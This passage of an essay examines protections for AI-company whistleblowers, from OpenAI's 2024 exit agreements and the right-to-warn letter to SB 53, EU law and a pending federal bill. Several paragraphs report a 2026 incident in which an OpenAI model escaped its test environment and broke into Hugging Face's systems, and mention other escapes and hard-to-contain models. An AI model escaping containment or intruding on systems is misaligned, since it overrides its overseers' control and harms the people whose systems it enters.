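On 23 May OpenAI backed down. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company promised not to cancel vested units, dropped the non-disparagement clause from future paperwork, and released former staff from it unless the promise not to criticise had been mutual. It did not release anyone from confidentiality. In some of the emails, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. One former employee, Jeremy Schlatter, was released from the clause by email but still felt unable to mention it, because he had promised never to reveal that it existed,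 and he had to write back to ask whether he could.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from this period, suggested that OpenAI might have released only some people, since so few had publicly confirmed being released. Piper, who had stayed in touch with about half a dozen former employees, was confident that the release was broad.

OpenAI may not have been able to carry out the threat. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo and other former employees without charge, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, and that an employer can't make someone sign a new promise in order to keep wages. If he was right, the threat worked mainly because people believed it or did not want to test it in court. Beth Barnes, who signed the release and later ran the AI evaluation group METR, recalled that fear of losing money had never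 affected what she said. In her experience, confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power over careers and collaborations did more to keep researchers quiet than the clause OpenAI gave up.

US securities law rewards people who report violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and forbids companies to obstruct them. According to Longterm Wiki, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024 about another part of OpenAI's paperwork, which they said broke the law by making employees give up their right to these rewards. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that the agreements also appeared to require staff to ask permission before making disclosures. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. The complaint had a firmer legal basis than most worries about AI, but only because it concerned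 money and reporting rights, since a fear that a model is dangerous gives the SEC nothing to enforce.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Without mentioning Ellsberg, they argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share it. They added that until governments supervise the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.

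Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. The four who still worked there signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo said in a report carried by the NZ Herald. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about.

The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, gave the example of the company's published but voluntary framework for testing its models for dangerous abilities before release. If managers rushed the tests, OpenAI would break its word to the public but not necessarily the law, and an employee who noticed could complain only to the company itself. Mowshowitz concluded that regulation would help even where it is hard to enforce,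 because the law would then protect employees who reported some of these concerns.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no retaliation through vested equity.
2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
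4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle, so the argument was about the fourth. Under it, employees must use a company's anonymous process before going public if that process is adequate. If the company has no such process, they remain free to go straight to the public. In either case, they should not release confidential information unnecessarily. But the signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and in practice that would often be the employee.

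Joshua Achiam of OpenAI attacked this point. He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist, but he thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that leaks from leading AI companies could be dangerous. He also thought the letter would backfire. He wrote that staff at these companies could already talk in public about AI killing everyone as long as they kept confidences, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if those researchers reserved the right to expose a launch.

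Amanda Askell of Anthropic, another AI company, replied from experience that colleagues asked for her view on launches they knew she might delay, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply deals with objections raised internally, which is not quite what Achiam was worried about. Mowshowitz defended the signatories against the charge that they wanted carte blanche but agreed that the fourth principle went too far. He preferred a regulator who could hear secrets in confidence. Failing that, he thought, an employee facing a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences. That is close to what Ellsberg did, and as a policy it has the same weakness of relying on someone willing to be ruined.

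Raising concerns internally also carries risks. Aschenbrenner said that he received a formal warning for sending OpenAI's board a memo about poor security, and later heard that the memo was why the company fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information in a document. He said he had removed anything confidential from it. If his account is accurate, it supports Ellsberg's view that going through channels mostly marks a person as a troublemaker.

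### How far the comparison holds

Shapira and Michael Ellsberg compare the two cases loosely. Kokotajlo's actions more closely resemble Ellsberg's signing of the 1969 RAND letter than his copying of the Pentagon Papers, because Kokotajlo gave up money to argue in public and leaked no secrets.

Ellsberg leaked the secrets of an elected government, and he could say that voters were entitled to know why it had taken them to war. A company's secrets are its property, and a leak may mostly help competitors. Some are also dangerous to reveal. Aschenbrenner argued in a memo that OpenAI was guarding its technology too loosely against Chinese spies, so secrecy can have a security purpose as well as a commercial one. One reply is that a warning about skipped tests need not include anything that would help a spy, just as Ellsberg could hold back four volumes and still make his point. Achiam would have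 accepted a right to discuss risk without revealing confidential material, but that right would not cover Hilton's example, because the fact that a company skipped its tests is itself confidential.

The penalties also differ. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison. An AI employee who speaks out is more likely to face dismissal, lost equity or a lawsuit for damages, although stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime. But the pressure to stay silent may not be much weaker, since fear of losing contracts turned many of Ellsberg's RAND colleagues against the 1969 letter.

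The First Amendment restricts what the government may do to speakers, so it does not directly restrict a private AI company that enforces a contract against an employee who goes public. A court would have to enforce that contract, and courts are part of the government. But in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a source from suing newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him, because the law on keeping promises applies to everyone and the newspapers had chosen to make one. In *Snepp*, the Court enforced the contract even though the employer was the government. The 1971 ruling might therefore help a newspaper that obtained an AI company's documents, but not the employee who supplied them. An employee needs a statute, or a reason in contract or employment law why the promise is invalid, which is why Lessig argued about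 wages and not free speech. Ellsberg spoke more bluntly about the amendment's limits in Foresight Institute's *Daniel Ellsberg*, a podcast recorded when he was 90. He asked whether it had protected Americans from the nuclear arms race or Vietnam, and answered, "No, it didn't. Everybody kept their mouths shut."

The largest difference is that Ellsberg had 7,000 pages of evidence, while the signatories had a warning. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out on the day of the letter that Kokotajlo had made only one specific allegation in the *New York Times*: that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer offered the confidentiality agreements as one possible reason for the lack of detail. They probably explain part of it but can't explain all of it, because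 Kokotajlo said in a podcast interview that month that nobody needs OpenAI's secrets to see the danger of AGI. If that is right, the general case for worry was already public, and the agreements hid how particular companies were behaving.

Documents did make a difference in 2024, but they concerned OpenAI's exit agreements rather than the safety of its technology. While the public had only former employees' accounts of the agreements, Altman could answer with an apology and a claim of ignorance. That claim became much harder to sustain once Vox had the signed paperwork, and OpenAI began releasing people from the agreements the next day. The episode supported Ellsberg's argument that a witness needs documents.

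Even a full set of internal papers might not settle that question. The Pentagon Papers showed what officials had known and said about events that had already happened. Much of what worries AI employees is a forecast, and a leaked forecast shows only what somebody at the company expected. Michael Ellsberg's test avoids this problem by looking for internal estimates much worse than the public ones, which would show a gap between what leaders believe and what they tell people. He told Shapira that such a gap existed over Vietnam, where nobody inside believed in the domino theory. Gelb thought the opposite. If AI executives are sincerely mistaken in the way Gelb described, their private estimates will match their public statements, and a leak will not reveal any deception.

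A claim that a company broke a promise is easier to check than a prediction about what AI will do. OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Aschenbrenner, who was on that team, said the company did not keep the promise, and internal records could show whether he was right.

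## New protections and new disclosures, 2025–2026

Jacob Hilton pointed out in 2024 that an AI company could break its own safety promises without breaking the law. California has partly closed that gap. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework included safety tests and the company rushed them, it would now be breaking California law, and an employee could report the violation.

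### State and European law

SB 53 also protects warnings about danger when nobody has broken a rule, but only if the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* objects that this definition leaves out most of the harms people have complained about so far, such as biased hiring tools and damage to children's mental health.

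The new protections cover few employees, only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so an engineer who discovers a problem outside their own job may have no claim. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments. According to Transformer, SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had defined employees more broadly. Other employees in California rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53, but not reports of dangers that break no law.

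SB 53 gives strong protection to the people it covers. A company may not punish them for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, and may not use a contract to stop them. The list of permitted recipients does not include journalists. The largest companies must run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, an employee need only show that the warning contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the warning. A judge can also block the punishment during the case.

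Frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. They mainly require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so an employee there would rely on general employment law for protection. In one way, that law protects workers more than California's does. New York protects a worker who tells a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and Illinois has used similar wording since 2025.

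In the European Union, the AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI, opened an online tool in November 2025 for insiders to report concerns securely. A 2019 directive protects whistleblowers from retaliation, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive goes further than American law because it can protect someone who talks to the press. Usually, that person must first have reported to the authorities and seen no adequate action, or must have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, so the directive does not protect someone who reports a danger that no EU rule covers.

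### The federal bill

The U.S. Congress has been considering a lower threshold. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI or a company's "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have had that danger standard for decades. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

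The bill would also cover reports of security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, so it would probably have protected Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board. Workers could report to a superior, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress. Those punished for reporting could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

The bill does not protect disclosures to the press. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) thought this sensible because a broader law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. They also expected that the bill would not cover fears of highly speculative future harm, which is a large exception because so many warnings about AI are forecasts.

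In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Grassley's original bill is still pending, the National Whistleblower Center reports, so AI employees cannot rely on it in December 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

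Sayidali and colleagues think the bill will leave gaps even if it passes. It would help people only after they had spoken. A company could not enforce a silencing agreement against a whistleblower, but it could still ask everyone to sign one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in March 2026 that sweeping agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. In finance, an SEC rule makes it a violation merely to impose such an agreement, and Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy that rule.

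The bill would also cover only people a company pays. Unpaid academics and other outside testers do much of the serious safety testing, and a company can withdraw their access when it dislikes what they find. The bill provides for double back pay but does not mention shares, and a court might decide that shares in a private company are too speculative to count. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported figures that put equity at 44 to 57 per cent of engineers' pay at Anthropic. They also cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California appeal court held that stock options are not wages. That ruling makes Lessig's argument about OpenAI's exit terms look weaker than it did in 2024.

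Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" because it would require an employee to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. They would also protect employees who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This is close to the fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter, but it also specifies who decides whether other channels have failed. The employee would decide first, and a court could later review whether the employee's belief was reasonable.

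### One warning, followed through the rules

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI in California had foreseen this.

The researcher would probably tell a manager first, and then the state attorney general. SB 53 treats both reports alike. The researcher's job fits the definition of a covered employee, and a cyberattack by an uncontrolled model is a listed type of incident. But a break-in at one company is unlikely to injure 50 people or cost $1 billion, so a researcher who predicted exactly what happened might have no protection, while one who reasonably feared something much worse would be protected. Reporting a broken rule, if there was one, would be safer. If OpenAI had skipped a containment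 check that its published framework required, SB 53 would protect the researcher, and the general whistleblower law would protect colleagues in other jobs.

Sayidali and colleagues use the same example and conclude that present law leaves it unclear whether someone who warned the government would be protected. The federal bill would make this clearer because it sets no minimum number of casualties. OpenAI could still argue that putting the model in a closed test environment was an appropriate response, and a court would have to decide whether it was. Neither law would protect an outside tester whom OpenAI did not pay, even if the tester made the same report.

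Suppose the attorney general does nothing and the researcher goes to a newspaper. The newspaper would be largely free to print the story, thanks in part to the 1971 ruling. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the researcher for going to the press, and OpenAI could fire the researcher and sue for breach of confidentiality. The earlier report to the attorney general would still be protected, but OpenAI could say it had acted because of the newspaper disclosure, which is the kind of independent reason a court would ask for. Ellsberg turned to the press after senators had declined to act, and neither measure would protect an American AI employee for doing the same.

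In Europe the researcher might still be protected. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and ignoring a model's likely escape could breach that duty. But the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so the researcher's protection would be uncertain if the model were still being tested.

### What the companies promise

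Because the law is patchy, a company's own rules matter more. OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published one about a year later. Transformer found OpenAI's policy general, with few guarantees. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them, and OpenAI can dismiss most staff at will.

Anthropic made a more specific promise about criticism in its October 2024 safety framework. It said that no non-disparagement clause would stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Schlatter would not have had to ask whether he could mention his own agreement under that promise. The promise does not cover confidential information, so it would not help a researcher who takes internal test results to a newspaper.

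Executives worry that wide protections would make their companies unmanageable, or let staff release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. One AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, over its campaign for companies to publish their policies. Karl Koch, who runs AIWI, says good internal channels catch problems before they become scandals. He also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what they do about them. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had not promised to do so. Transformer's reporter, who had worked on the Snowden documents, observed that almost all whistleblowers try an official channel before they approach a journalist. If so, executives who fear leaks would benefit from building internal channels that work.

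### How insiders spoke in 2026

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because concerns about child safety rarely meet its definition of a catastrophe.

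On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names. The petition asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it starts to move beyond human control. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the petition, and that he too wanted the government to have such tools. Like the 1969 RAND letter, the petition argued about policy with the employer's knowledge and revealed no secrets. Its signatories took less risk than those of 2024.

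In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote of his employer and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Michael Ellsberg's test is whether private estimates are much worse than public ones. When a senior employee publishes a figure like Hubinger's, whistleblowers have less of a gap to expose, though executives may hold other views privately.

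In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) attributes this frankness largely to bargaining power. The best researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and their employers can't easily replace them.

The new protections still have limits. On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, two days after its president had signed a voluntary White House accord that commits companies to work with outside evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Another, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The third, Jasmine Wang, said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes.

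OpenAI says all three researchers went outside company procedures, while they say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (Koch, 2026), sides with the researchers. But Koch campaigns for whistleblowers, and OpenAI has not published evidence that would let anyone else judge. The dispute does show that an agreement to cooperate with evaluators does little to clarify what employees may share.

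*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, gave the broadest account of insiders' fears. It drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic did not dispute the worry. Its spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

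None of these insiders published a cache of internal documents. Mills relied on interviews and public statements, the petition set out a policy, and the dismissals left the public with rival accounts. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because the victim announced it, and OpenAI then published a technical report. Koch notes that outside investigators exposed at least one other escape that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. Two dozen sources who agree are much harder to dismiss than one, but readers cannot check what anonymous sources saw, and neither company had to explain a particular test result or memo. Ellsberg thought only documents could overcome this difficulty.

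### Classified AI work

Ellsberg's case would apply most directly to an AI project that the government had classified. The government and AI companies are already working closely together. In June 2026, President Trump asked developers to voluntarily submit new models for government review before release, with a role for the director of the National Security Agency (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were developing safety measures in secret. Secret work is not necessarily classified, but it could easily become so.

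If the test results in the Hugging Face example were classified, giving them to a newspaper could be a crime under the Espionage Act, whatever the researcher's motive, and not just grounds for a dispute with the employer. State law would also offer less protection. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The federal bill would protect only "lawful" acts, so it would not cover giving classified material to someone without clearance. Gitau and colleagues want to protect employees who go public, but even they would make an exception for classified information.

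The researcher could still approach people with clearance, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Federal law already protects many contractors' employees who report wrongdoing through official channels. On 30 November the House listed the Senate's Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act for floor consideration, according to Newsroom America. These channels work only if the people who receive the report are willing to act, and Fulbright was not willing when Ellsberg approached him.

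Classification would also strengthen the moral case for disclosure, since the researcher could then make Ellsberg's argument about what voters are entitled to know. The counterargument would be stronger too, because details of a powerful model might help a foreign government in a way that an old history of the Vietnam War could not.

The Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Representative Rashida Tlaib that Congress has not passed, would require prosecutors in Espionage Act cases to prove that a leaker intended to injure the United States or help a foreign power. The leaker could explain the purpose of the disclosure to the jury and argue that it served the public interest. Journalists and publishers would face much less risk of prosecution under that law. The bill would not protect the researcher's job or security clearance, and it would not help an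 employee who disclosed only a company's secrets.
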